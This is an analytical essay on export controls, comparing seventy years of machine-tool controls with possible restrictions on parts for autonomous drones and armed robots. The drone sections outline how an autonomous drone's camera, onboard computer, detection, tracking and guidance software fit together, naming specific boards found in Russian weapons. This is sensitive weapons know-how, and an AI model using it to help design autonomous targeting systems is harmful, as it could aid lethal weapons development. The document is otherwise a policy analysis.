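# What machine-tool export controls teach about restricting parts for military robots

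## Machine tools, export controls and the parts of an autonomous weapon

An export control is a law that forbids companies to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad without their government's permission. Since 1950 the United States and its allies have applied such controls to machine tools, the powered machines that cut, grind and shape metal parts. Most machine tools do civilian work, but the most precise ones also make submarine propellers and jet-engine blades. Western governments wanted to keep these machines out of the Soviet Union and, later, other rival arms industries.

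Governments have more recently applied export controls to the motors, engines, radios, navigation receivers and computer chips inside military drones. Like machine tools, these are mostly civilian goods. Some drones can now find and strike a target that no person has chosen, so restricting parts is one conceivable way to slow the spread of autonomous weapons. The machine-tool controls provide more than seventy years of experience for testing that idea.

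### What a machine tool does

A machine tool removes metal from a solid block until only the part remains. A mill cuts with a spinning cutter, and a grinder uses an abrasive wheel. An axis is a direction in which the machine can move or turn the cutter or the part. A simple mill has three axes, all straight lines: left and right, forward and back, up and down. A five-axis machine adds two rotations by tilting the cutter, turning the table under the part, or both. The length of the straight axes limits the size of the part. Some mills are many metres long and cut aircraft structures, while others fit in a workshop and cut small medical items.

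A numerical controller, usually shortened to CNC, is the dedicated computer that moves the axes according to a program. The program lists the positions the cutter must pass through, and the controller moves all the axes so that they reach each position together. Engineers call this contouring. A five-axis machine cannot do this if it has to tilt the part and lock it in place before cutting, so it cannot follow a surface that twists along the cutter's path.

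Five axes are enough to position a cutter because three numbers fix the location of its tip, two angles fix the direction it points, and its spin about its own length does not affect the shape. On a three-axis mill the direction never changes, which is fine for a flat plate or a shallow mould. But a propeller blade twists from root to tip, and on many propellers and turbine wheels the blades overlap, so a cutter that comes straight down cannot reach the metal underneath.

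The cutter's direction also affects the finish. A round-ended cutter leaves small ridges between passes, with a height of roughly $h = s^2/8R$, where $s$ is the distance between passes and $R$ is the radius of the cutter's tip. With a 5 mm radius and passes 1 mm apart, the ridges are 0.025 mm high. A five-axis machine can instead tilt a flat-ended cutter of the same radius 5 degrees from upright, which cuts a nearly flat patch like a round tip with a radius of about 57 mm. This reduces the ridges to around 0.002 mm without slowing the work. Without that option, a worker has to polish the ridges away by hand, which alters the shape. A submarine propeller's shape determines where the water pressure falls low enough for bubbles to form, and collapsing bubbles make much of the noise that other navies use to find the submarine.

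In *Critical Technology Assessment of Five Axis Simultaneous Control Machine Tools*, a study for the US Commerce Department, Watts, Bolton and Miller (2009) found that civilian buyers chose five-axis machines because one machine could finish a part that used to pass through several, with a chance of error each time someone repositioned it. Companies applying for export licences had listed end uses such as making moulds for shoe soles and equipment for the artificial insemination of cattle. The Defense Department's list of military uses for milling, turning and grinding machines includes quiet propellers, compressor blades, gyroscope parts and nuclear weapons. A dual-use item is a good, program or body of know-how with both civilian and military applications. The five-axis machine is a clear example, because a shoe-mould maker and a propeller maker can want the same model.

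### How a control works from list to penalty

Governments start with a control list, a published list of items that exporters may not ship without a licence. Each entry defines an item by technical limits, and the value above which the item is controlled is called the threshold. The 2009 US list, for instance, covered five-axis mills and grinders based solely on the number of axes the controller could move at once. Neighbouring entries applied to software that let a controller contour on more than four axes, and to the know-how for building the machines.

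Whether an exporter needs a licence, a government's permission for a given export, also depends on the destination. At that time, American makers could ship five-axis machines to 31 countries, most of them allies, without a licence. For anywhere else, they had to apply for one and tell officials what the machine was, who would receive it and what the buyer meant to do with it. Officials worry mainly about diversion, the movement of an exported item to a user or use that the licence or the law forbids. For example, a real factory with a genuine order for aircraft parts may buy a machine that ends up in a shipyard two years later.

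US officials rarely refuse applications to export machine tools. Watts and colleagues counted 217 US applications for five-axis mills and grinders between 2001 and 2007. Officials approved 184 and denied three because of sanctions or the risk of diversion. They returned the other 30 without a decision, mostly because the applicant had not supplied the technical or end-use details officers asked for. These figures show that most of the daily work is getting information from buyers and sellers. They don't measure how many exports the control prevented, since a company that expects a refusal may never apply.

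A government can also list buyers instead of goods. On 25 November 2026 the European Union put 15 Russian entities under tighter trade restrictions for supporting Russia's arms industry, according to the Council of the EU's *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine* (2026). The restrictions apply to dual-use goods and advanced technologies, and the same decision delisted one organisation after it had stopped the conduct at issue and given assurances about sales to Russia, according to The Brussels Times' *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted* (2026). Officials who list a buyer don't have to define a threshold, but the buyer can order through a company that nobody has listed yet.

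The exporter or a freight agent then files a customs declaration with a description of the goods, their value, the recipient and, where the law requires one, the licence. Customs officers compare the papers and open few crates. Tariff codes classify goods by kind, not performance, so a controlled five-axis machining centre and a simpler one that needs no licence can have the same code. An exporter who misdescribes a machine therefore has a fair chance of getting it across the border, and much of the enforcement happens later, when investigators find the machine somewhere it should not be.

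Governments punish the seller, because the buyer is usually out of reach. The usual penalties are fines, prison terms and the loss of export rights, but some have been harsher. After Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold advanced milling machines to the Soviet navy's suppliers, the US Congress shut both companies out of the American market for three years. In *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, Marks (2023) also describes a smaller case that is closer to drones. In 2004 the US government fined Boeing over gyroscope chips and sensor controls that had gone to China inside the flight boxes of 94 passenger jets. The State Department had judged the same technology critical to the guidance of the Maverick, an air-to-ground missile.

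### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

One country's control achieves little if another country sells the same machine, so governments have tried to agree on their lists. From 1950 to 1994 the Western states did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) dates its framework to November 1949 and the start of its work to 1 January 1950, while a declassified CIA account dates the decision to create a permanent committee to that same January. The founding members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. When Australia joined in April 1989, CoCom had 17 members, which the political scientist Michael Mastanduno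 lists as Japan, Australia and every NATO state except Iceland. The members had no treaty, only a gentlemen's agreement to follow rules that they adopted unanimously, and the committee itself could not punish anyone. It kept separate lists for munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods, and metalworking machinery headed the ten groups under embargo on the industrial list. A firm that wanted to sell such a machine to the communist bloc needed an exception approved by every member. The embargo list grew from 86 items in November 1949 to 285 in January 1952, during the Korean War, and had shrunk to 118 by July 1958.

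CoCom lost its target when the Cold War ended. Its members agreed in November 1993 to close it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994, although they went on applying its lists under national law until a successor was ready. They agreed on one in December 1995 at Wassenaar, near The Hague. In July 1996, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins, 33 founding states agreed on its basic document, and the new lists took effect that November. The Arrangement now has 42 members, according to its *About Us* page. Russia was a founder and India joined later, but China has never joined. Members share a munitions list and a dual-use list of nine categories. Five-axis machines fall in the category for material processing, while the categories for electronics, computers, telecommunications, sensors, navigation and propulsion cover the industries that supply drones. Every six months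 members report to one another their arms transfers, and certain dual-use sales and refusals, to states outside the group. Each state decides its own licences, and the Arms Control Association stresses that members cannot veto one another's exports as CoCom's members could.

### A small attack drone, part by part

Most of the parts in a small attack drone are there to keep it in the air. The most common type in recent fighting is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a cheap craft with four rotors that a pilot flies into its target by video link. Its frame is usually a few plates of carbon fibre with an electric motor at each corner. Two motors turn clockwise and two anticlockwise so that their twisting forces cancel, and the drone climbs, tilts and turns only by changing the speeds of the motors. A speed controller, a small circuit between the battery and each motor, sets how fast the motor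 spins by feeding current to its windings in turn. A one-way attack drone of the Shahed type has to cover hundreds of kilometres, so it has wings, a piston engine and a fuel tank instead.

The autopilot balances the drone's four rotors, which no pilot could do by hand. It is a circuit board with a small processor and motion sensors that measure rotation and acceleration. Hundreds of times a second or more, it compares the drone's actual tilt with the tilt the pilot has commanded, works out a correction and sends new speeds to the speed controllers. With a satellite-navigation receiver attached, many autopilots can also fly to a set of coordinates unaided. A radio carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back, though some drones trail a thin optical fibre instead, because jammers cannot interfere with it.

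*A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. A one-way attack drone that flies on autopilot to fixed coordinates does not meet this definition, because a person chose the coordinates before launch. Autonomy in this sense requires equipment that can tell a target from its surroundings and act on the result.

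On a small drone that equipment is a camera, an onboard computer and software. To detect targets, a neural network, a program that has learned from large numbers of labelled pictures, draws a box around anything in each video frame that resembles a tank, a truck or a person. A rule picks one of the boxes, a tracking program follows the chosen object from frame to frame, and a guidance program turns its position in the picture into steering commands for the autopilot. Guidance takes very little computing. The crudest method keeps the box in the middle of the frame. A better one, which missile designers have used for decades, sets sideways acceleration equal to a constant, usually between three and five, times the closing speed times the rate at which the line to the target is turning. Detection needs more computing, which is why the drone has a separate computer, but a board the size of a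 bank card can do it, with a chip of the kind used in security cameras and hobby robots.

| | FPV drone under a pilot | One-way attack drone sent to coordinates | FPV drone that picks its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust | Four electric motors, speed controllers | Piston engine, one propeller | Four electric motors, speed controllers |
| Energy | Battery | Fuel | Battery |
| Balance | Autopilot | Autopilot | Autopilot |
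| Finding the way | Pilot, by video | Satellite navigation, motion sensors | Any of these, then the camera |
| Radio or fibre link | Essential | Optional | Optional |
| Camera | Essential, for the pilot | Unnecessary | Essential, for the computer |
| Onboard computer for images | Unnecessary | Unnecessary | Essential |
| Choice of target | Pilot, in flight | Planner, before launch | Software, in flight |

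The two FPV drones in the table differ by one circuit board and some code. A drone that finds its own target can work without the radio link that jammers attack, so an export control that made good radios scarce might push a drone maker towards autonomy.

Many drone makers now offer a third arrangement that falls between the two. The pilot marks a target on the screen and the software takes over for the last stretch, when the drone is low and the signal weakest. This falls short of the Red Cross's definition because a person has still selected the target. But the camera, computer, tracking and guidance are the same as in a fully autonomous drone, where a rule selects the target instead of a pilot, so a customs officer who opened up both drones could not tell them apart. Armed ground robots fall into much the same groups.

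### What a control on parts could be expected to do

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and none is close. The states parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, and their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate such a treaty, after opposition from the United States and Russia (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). A group of government experts has 2027 and 2028 to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (quoted in Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Governments will decide whether to make the text binding only after it is drafted.

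Any government can impose export controls on its own companies without waiting for that, and the laws, licensing offices and control lists already exist. It is harder to predict what the controls would accomplish. They might deny a buyer the weapon outright, which is what people tend to hope for, or they might only delay the weapon, raise its price, or leave the buyer with worse parts and fewer drones.

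The Cold War record gives some reason to keep hopes modest. *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, by Galeev and Sastry, deals mainly with computers and concludes that CoCom worked on the whole but leaked steadily, even under conditions about as favourable as such a body could have. The world was split into two camps that traded little with each other, and the leading industrial powers had decades to develop common procedures. Many of the leaks happened because officials lost track of goods after they left the factory.

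Drone parts are harder to track than machine tools. A five-axis machine weighs tonnes, comes from one of a limited number of makers, and often needs the maker's technicians to install it. Motors and circuit boards are sold by the thousand through dealers who never learn who the final user is. But drone makers depend more on repeat purchases. A machine tool that evades export controls can cut propellers for twenty years, whereas an attack drone destroys its parts when it strikes, so the buyer has to get the next batch past the controls as well. The machine-tool record can help to settle whether these repeat purchases give officials enough leverage to make up for the size and anonymity of the trade. It can also help to settle whether controls would affect autonomy in particular, given that nearly every part works just as well in a piloted drone.

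## Choosing what to control: parts, production machines or know-how

A government that wants to keep a rival from building a weapon can restrict the parts, the machines that make them, or the know-how. For a submarine propeller, these are the propeller itself, the five-axis machine that cuts it, and the knowledge of how to shape a quiet blade. For a drone, they are the motors and circuit boards, the factory equipment that makes them, and the engineering knowledge behind both. Officials have to choose before they write any control-list entry, because the choice decides whether they will deal mostly with freight agents, machine builders or engineers.

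### The case for guarding know-how

CoCom's lists consisted mainly of products. In 1976 a task force of industry executives and officials, led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive vice president of Texas Instruments, told the US Defense Department that this was the wrong focus. The task force's report, the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), became known as the Bucy report.

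Four subcommittees studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. Each ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another, and their rankings agreed closely. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked first. Production equipment ranked sixth if the seller supplied the know-how with it and eleventh if not. Selling a product without operating and maintenance data ranked fourteenth, and trade exhibits ranked last.

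The task force reasoned that a product gives its buyer little beyond its use, because engineers who take it apart rarely discover how the factory made it. Know-how lets the buyer go on making the product and then improve it. A government can cut off spare parts after a quarrel, but it cannot take back what foreign engineers have learned. Meanwhile the Commerce Department was receiving more than 200 licence applications a day and seemed to give a routine sale as much attention as a plan to train engineers. The task force wanted to free most products from control and use the time saved to review deals in which a seller actively teaches a buyer.

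The Bucy report made an exception for "keystone" equipment, its term for the one special machine that completes a production line of otherwise ordinary machines. Computer-controlled machines often met this description. For example, a shipyard with a foundry, cranes and ordinary lathes may lack only a five-axis mill to make quiet propellers. The exception is a reason to control that mill even though it is a product.

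The task force also expected controls to protect breakthroughs better than gradual improvements, because few people understand a breakthrough and its owners know what it is worth. When a technology improves in small steps, a lagging country catches up anyway, partly because the methods spread.

The Bucy report changed American policy by turning attention from a buyer's stated purpose to what a military could do with the technology, according to the historians Mario Daniels and John Krige, whose work is discussed in Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America*. The Defense Department drew up a list of militarily critical technologies. By 1982, the Reagan administration wanted to lengthen that list and persuade academics to reduce Soviet access to open research, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

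That last proposal shows the first difficulty with controlling know-how. Engineers pass it on in lectures, visits and job moves, so a government that restricts it has to police its own laboratories. Second, not all the allies could join in, because some CoCom members, as the task force noted, had laws covering products but not technical data. Third, the policy depends on few people having the knowledge. CNAS (2020), a Washington think tank, argued that know-how had spread widely enough to erode American controls, which date from a time of overwhelming American dominance.

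The narrower claim that know-how matters where companies keep it secret is better supported. In the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a subpanel on industrial materials found that patents usually disclosed what advanced materials contained, while firms kept the processing methods as trade secrets. But secrecy alone is a weak barrier, since in three of the four industries the Bucy task force studied, some companies had sold methods their competitors considered proprietary, either for cash or for access to a closed market.

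A Soviet licensing case supports the warning about irreversibility. *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the Commerce Department licensed an American company in 1978 to give the Soviet Union technical data on protective coatings. The Defense Department had earlier worried that the coatings would improve military gas turbines. The government suspended the licences in January 1980, after the invasion of Afghanistan. By then the company had not shipped most of the related equipment, but it had already handed over all the data and some of the training, which the suspension could not undo.

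### The array processor that nobody listed

The same GAO study describes a case in which officials approved the export of a product because they did not recognise what it could do. In 1970 the Commerce Department licensed an American manufacturer to sell the Soviet Union five systems for collecting and analysing seismic data. Oil companies use such systems to look for underground structures that may hold petroleum. Many sensors record echoes from the rock, and a computer combines them. The computing equipment included array transform processors, which perform the same arithmetic on long rows of numbers at high speed.

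Submarine hunters need that arithmetic too. Underwater microphones spaced apart pick up a submarine's sound at slightly different times. A computer can shift each recording by the right delay and add them together, so that sound from one direction grows in proportion to the number of microphones, $M$, while unrelated noise grows only as $\sqrt{M}$. With 100 microphones, the submarine stands out from the noise ten times more clearly than with one. Soon after development of the array processor began in 1967, the US Naval Research Laboratory saw this use and started building its own equipment. When a company announced the first commercial model in mid-1968, reports of its value against submarines circulated widely.

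Of the eight disputed exports that GAO examined, this was the only one in which licensing officials failed to recognise the military risk. They had analysed the software, compared the equipment's speed and capacity with existing thresholds, and considered how much the systems would help Soviet oil production. They also knew that three East European countries had already received licences for similar systems. Array processors did not go on the control list until more than ten years after their development and eight years after that first export to the Soviet Union.

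GAO's auditors could not tell whether the reviewers had been careless or did not know about the technology. They thought a rule requiring the Defense Department to consult its own researchers would have prevented the sale. Reviewers asking the Bucy report's first screening question, whether a product has significant military use in itself, would have caught the array processor only if one of them had known about the sonar work. The thresholds did not help because officials had written them for general computers, and the new equipment fell mostly within them.

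Adding an item to an export control list takes time even after officials notice a danger. *Export Control as National Security Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, estimates two years or more when several countries act together. Russia received its first Iranian Shahed-136 drones in August 2022, and its engineers introduced two further variants during 2023, according to *From Shahed to Geran*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

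### Five tests for a good target

Officials can work out what makes a good target from the ways in which a buyer escapes a control. The buyer can find another seller, make a copy, redesign the weapon to do without the item, or smuggle the item in. A sensible buyer takes the quickest route, so the delay that a control achieves is roughly

$$D = \min(t_{\text{other seller}},\ t_{\text{copy}},\ t_{\text{redesign}},\ t_{\text{smuggle}}),$$

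where each $t$ is the time that one route takes. Four tests follow. The item should have few makers, take a long time to copy, be necessary to the weapon, and be easy to identify at a border. A fifth test, little civilian trade, matters for two reasons. A large civilian trade makes the control costly for honest companies, and it gives smugglers a crowd of legitimate shipments to hide among.

Because the formula takes a minimum, strength on one test does not make up for weakness on another. Restricting a chip that would take ten years to copy gives no protection if a dealer can get it across the border in two weeks.

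These tests are close to the official ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement's published criteria (2018) require a dual-use item to be a major or key element in military capabilities. Members then consider whether non-members sell it, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. For the Sensitive List, a shorter list of items that matter more, the criteria exclude "general commercially applied materials or components", which make up most of a small drone.

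Five-axis machines are a reasonably good target for export controls. Few companies make them, and copying one takes years because its accuracy depends on bearings, castings and calibration as well as on the design. They are close to necessary for making quiet propellers, although a shipyard can get part of the way with less capable mills and patient polishing. Civilian factories buy most of these machines, but in far smaller numbers than they buy circuit boards. Shipments are hard to overlook because a crated machine weighs several tonnes, even if its customs code does not show what the machine can do.

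The table applies the same rough judgements to the parts of drones and armed robots.

| Item | Few makers | Slow to copy | Necessary to the weapon | Little civilian trade | Identifiable at a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-axis machine | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Small electric motors | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Small piston and jet engines | Partly | Partly | Yes, for long range | Partly | Partly |
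| Radios | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Autopilots | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inertial sensors | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Thermal sensors | Partly | Yes | Mainly at night | Partly | Partly |
| Onboard AI computers | Partly | Yes | Yes, for autonomy | No | No |
| Precision gears | Partly | Partly | Some legged robots | Partly | Partly |
| Software | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Engines are the parts most like machine tools as a target for export controls. An attack drone with a range of hundreds of kilometres needs one, and an engine is bulky enough for a customs officer to recognise. Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone* reports that the Geran-4, a jet-powered Russian descendant of the Shahed, uses a Chinese engine, and gives the model. But engines have little to do with a drone's autonomy. FPV drones need small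 electric motors just as much, but these are much harder to control, because any workshop that can wind copper wire around a steel core and buy magnets can make them.

Inertial sensors, the motion sensors on an autopilot board, are necessary and difficult to make, but phones and cars contain them too. Hayes (2025) studied weapon debris with investigators from Conflict Armament Research for *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* and found that control regimes had long treated inertial units and antennas as low-risk, although both were key components of the missiles and drones. Officials seem to have had little alternative under the usual criteria, since controlling these sensors would affect far more phones than weapons.

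Thermal sensors, which form an image from heat, are better suited to export controls. Few companies make the detector arrays, which require specialised production lines. But a drone can use an ordinary camera by day, so a control would mostly protect people and vehicles at night.

Autopilots and radios score badly on nearly every test. The radio is not strictly necessary. Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone* reports that Russian engineers gave one drone, the V2U, a modem with a Ukrainian mobile company's SIM card so its pilot could use that company's network. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another Russian drone that carried a camera and a computer but had no visible control antenna.

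Precision gears matter for walking robots, whose joints need slow, strong movement from fast, weak motors. In a strain-wave gear, a flexible ring with, say, 200 teeth turns inside a rigid ring with 202. Each full turn of the motor moves the joint by two teeth, a reduction of 100 to 1 with almost no looseness. Industrial robot arms use the same gears. Designers have two ways to avoid a control on strain-wave gears, because many four-legged robots manage with simple low-ratio gears and larger motors, and an armed robot on wheels or tracks doesn't need such joints.

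### Durable machines and disposable parts

The largest difference between the cases, which the table leaves out, is whether the buyer still needs the maker after delivery. Over a machine tool's long working life, its spindle wears, its accuracy drifts and its controller fails, so the owner keeps needing parts and technicians from the maker. A government can therefore still hamper the owner by restricting parts and service, even after the machine has evaded export controls. Restricting service would not work for drone motors, because the factory orders a new motor instead of having the old one repaired.

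This changes how much evasion a control can tolerate. If a control stops a share $s$ of shipments, the buyer has to order an average of $1/(1-s)$ items for each one that arrives. The Orange Pi 5, a single-board computer found in a Russian drone, costs $120 to $150, about a third of the price of an ordinary FPV drone, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech*. The drone and computer together therefore cost around $540. If officials seized half of all the boards, the buyer would pay for two to get one, and the total would rise to about $675. That is a significant increase of a quarter per drone, but a country at war can pay it. The buyer would be worse off if boards were scarce and money alone could not replace them.

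Drone components are also far more numerous than advanced machine tools. Hayes cites an estimate that a single Russian factory built at least 4,700 Shahed-type drones between January and August 2024. Investigators documented nearly 2,000 electronic components in a sample of 20 such drones, or roughly 100 in each. At that rate, the factory used close to half a million components in eight months. By comparison, US officials handled 217 applications for five-axis mills and grinders in seven years.

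The one advantage of restricting parts that get used up is that the controls work faster. A factory that loses access to new machine tools keeps producing with the ones it has, but a drone factory that loses its components stops once its stock runs out, and stocks may be small. Hayes describes a power converter, made in China in January 2023, that investigators pulled from a Shahed in Ukraine on 22 April that year. Of more than 1,400 components in the sample whose brand they could identify, all but 15 came from companies outside Russia and Iran. A complete cut-off would hurt production within months, but officials would have to maintain it for as long as the war lasted.

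They might try to avoid this problem by controlling the machines that make drone parts, as the keystone argument suggests. Most of these machines are poor candidates because they are ordinary factory equipment, such as coil winders, moulds and machines that place chips on circuit boards. Chipmaking machines are the exception, and since October 2022 the United States has imposed tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, as *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) recounts. But the chips in the cheapest drone computers are made with older processes that Chinese plants already run.

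### The computers in the wreckage

Only two rows of the table, onboard AI computers and software, are specific to autonomy. Investigators have good evidence on the computers because Ukraine's military intelligence service publishes what it finds in captured and crashed weapons in a database called War & Sanctions.

The most powerful boards there are Nvidia's Jetsons, small computers that the company markets for robots and factory automation. In June 2025 Ukrainian intelligence reported a Jetson Orin module in the V2U, which is designed to select its own targets. Later that month War & Sanctions' *Shahed-136 (GERAN-2) MS001* (2025) listed a Jetson Orin Nano Developer Kit, a version for building prototypes. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI-enabled “Klin” drone runs on US-made Nvidia modules* reports an older Jetson TX2 in another attack drone, the Klin. In March 2026 the intelligence service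 described Jetson-based modules in the Lancet, according to UNN's *The GUR confirmed "Lancet" debris during a Russian attack* (2026). That August it found a Jetson Orin in a new air-launched cruise missile, the S-71 Monochrome, according to Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia’s new Monochrome missile* (2026).

Other weapons use far cheaper computers. The Raspberry Pi, a British board popular in schools, runs the machine vision on recent Geran and Gerbera drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones hammer Russian supply lines* (2026). Euromaidan Press' *A $50 computer just flew Russia’s newest jet drone* describes one steering a Geran-4 into a grain ship. In December 2025, a Raspberry Pi 5 and a Chinese mini PC turned up in the Molniya-2R, a reconnaissance drone, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence* (2025).

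The two groups of boards mostly do different jobs. On the Geran, an operator picks out a truck or locomotive from about a kilometre away, and the Raspberry Pi keeps the drone locked on to it through jamming. This falls short of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon. The evidence of software choosing targets comes from drones with Jetson boards. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026), a lawyer's newsletter, describes a New York Times investigation of Molniya drones published in August 2026. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed boards were Jetson Orins, and investigators concluded that the drones had made the final targeting decision without human approval. This is plausible, but a board alone cannot prove it. Jackson also counted only nine Nvidia entries among the database's 6,377 component records in November 2026. Each entry covers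 a type of part in a type of weapon, so nine entries could represent a handful of drones or thousands.

A perfect control on Jetson boards would therefore not affect guidance in the last kilometre. Whether it would prevent drones from choosing their own targets depends on what substitutes are available. heise online's *Russian jet kamikaze drone with Raspberry Pi 4* points out that Chinese companies make boards with features and computing power comparable to the Raspberry Pi 4's. The Orange Pi 5, also Chinese, has a processor with a section dedicated to neural networks.

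The array processor is an uncomfortable precedent. A neural network also consists largely of multiplications and additions on long rows of numbers, and officials have again drawn the line by the size of the computer, this time knowing about the military use. Shilov (2026) observed in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that US controls cover the large AI accelerators in data centres but not the small hardware that can run a model locally.

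Western governments have dealt with the gap for Russia by restricting goods according to their destination. Their Common High Priority List identifies goods by customs code and draws on what investigators find in Russian weapons. Hayes credits it with improving companies' checks on goods that nobody had considered sensitive. Choosing what to restrict this way avoids the guesswork that failed with the array processor, but it works only after a weapon has been used.

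### Software that anyone can copy

Every drone in the table needs software, but software fails every other test. An overwhelming majority of the drones on both sides in Ukraine use open-source programs such as Betaflight, which configures the flight controller, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *How software modifications affects drone warfare*. Anyone can download the code and change it. When Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases in Operation Spider Web in June 2025, its drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program nearly 20 years old, according to 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*. Target-recognition programs have spread in the same way. Ukrainian engineers start from existing open-source vision models, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous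 Warfare*, and more than 200 Ukrainian companies now make AI-enabled drones, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons*.

Publication, like the teaching that worried Bucy, cannot be undone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that once a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that a neural network learns in training, nobody can recall them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) compares weights to encryption programs, whose export the United States tried and failed to restrict in the 1990s, and concludes that governments should control hardware instead. That is reasonable advice for data-centre chips, but for drones it would mean controlling boards that cost $50.

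A government can control software as long as one company holds the only copy. In January 2025 the United States placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed AI models, which developers keep to themselves. It later withdrew the rule but kept the legal powers behind it, according to *Sovereign by necessity*. A later letter required a licence before any transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person. Those are large general-purpose systems that run in data centres, whereas the program that finds a truck in a video frame is small enough to fit on a drone. An enemy who recovers the drone intact can therefore copy the program.

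A manufacturer can make a captured copy less useful. According to RBC-Ukraine, the TFL-1, a Ukrainian guidance module that costs $50 to $100, is locked to Ukrainian systems so that Russian forces cannot use a captured one on their own drones. Such locks protect a particular product, but a competitor can still build another from published models.

The third option is to control know-how, the help that engineers give one another, which was the Bucy report's main concern. An export law can forbid a company to train a foreign drone maker's staff, adapt a recognition program to new targets, or set up a production line. The Shahed drone shows how much such help can matter. Russia received its first Shaheds from Iran in August 2022, and in 2024 it made thousands of its own version under an Iranian licence. Both countries were already under heavy sanctions, and Western licensing officials had no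 say in the deal.

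## Setting the technical threshold

Once officials have chosen an item to control, they have to describe it precisely enough that an exporter, a licensing officer and a customs inspector would all classify it the same way. They usually do this with a measurable quantity. They care about the item's military value, but nobody can measure that directly, so the number on the control list stands in for it. The number may be a poor proxy from the start, and it becomes a worse one as ordinary products improve.

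### Counting axes

The American export control entry for machine tools, 2B001, covers numerically controlled machines for turning, milling and grinding. In 2009, the number of axes alone still determined whether a five-axis mill or grinder was controlled, and an exporter could find that number in a brochure.

A threshold based on the number of controlled axes needs rules for counting them. According to *The Commerce Control List* in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations, a tilting spindle counts as a rotary axis, but a second axis parallel to the first doesn't count, nor does the mechanism that reshapes a grinding wheel. The entry also covers any machine that can be fitted with numerical control according to its maker's specifications. Without that wording, a seller could avoid the restriction by shipping a machine without its controller, because it would then have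 no controlled axes.

Counting axes treats precise and imprecise machines alike. Watts and colleagues found that American five-axis models with less than two metres of travel had accuracies between 3 and 35 micrometres (µm, thousandths of a millimetre) under the main international standard, yet all of them needed a licence for the same destinations. A four-axis mill needed one under 2B001 only if it was accurate to 6 µm or better, so a four-axis machine accurate to 8 µm was free of a restriction that applied to a five-axis machine accurate only to 35 µm.

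The July 2009 assessment recommended an accuracy limit for five-axis mills, partly because factories in China and Taiwan already made less accurate ones. Its researchers had asked American makers and distributors which of 22 technical parameters best indicated a machine's quality. Most chose volumetric accuracy, which is how far the cutter's tip strays from its intended position anywhere in the working space. The National Institute of Standards and Technology agreed. But the industry had not settled on a way to measure it, so the assessment used the second most popular choice, the accuracy of each linear axis measured separately.

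That choice leaves out some errors that matter to the finished part. Suppose two axes should be at right angles but are off by 5 seconds of arc, or 5/3600 of a degree. After 500 mm of travel the cutter is 12 µm off course, even if each axis moves perfectly by itself.

The available figures were also hard to compare. One machine in the survey had an accuracy of 8 µm under the international standard and 4 µm under a Japanese one. Another scored 3 µm under the Japanese standard and 10 µm under a German one. Most manufacturers outside the allied countries published no accuracy figure, or gave one without the year of the standard they used.

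### Measuring an axis

To test an axis, an engineer sends it to a series of points along its length and uses a laser to measure where it actually stops. The engineer does this five times from each direction. At point $i$ the stops have an average error $\bar{x}_i$ and a standard deviation $s_i$, which measures how widely they scatter. Positioning accuracy is the width of a band that takes in nearly all the stops along the axis:

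$$A = \max_i(\bar{x}_i + 2s_i) - \min_i(\bar{x}_i - 2s_i).$$

A smaller $A$ is better. The 1988 edition of the international standard multiplied the standard deviation by three instead of two, which gave every machine a larger $A$. Control lists used that edition long after the standards body had cancelled it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that keeps the American list, moved to the 2006 edition in July 2012 with *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). It cut the limit for four-axis mills from 6 µm to 4.5 µm and the limit for some grinders from 4 µm to 3 µm. The lower limits accounted for the new way of calculating $A$, so they did not free a quarter of the old range from control.

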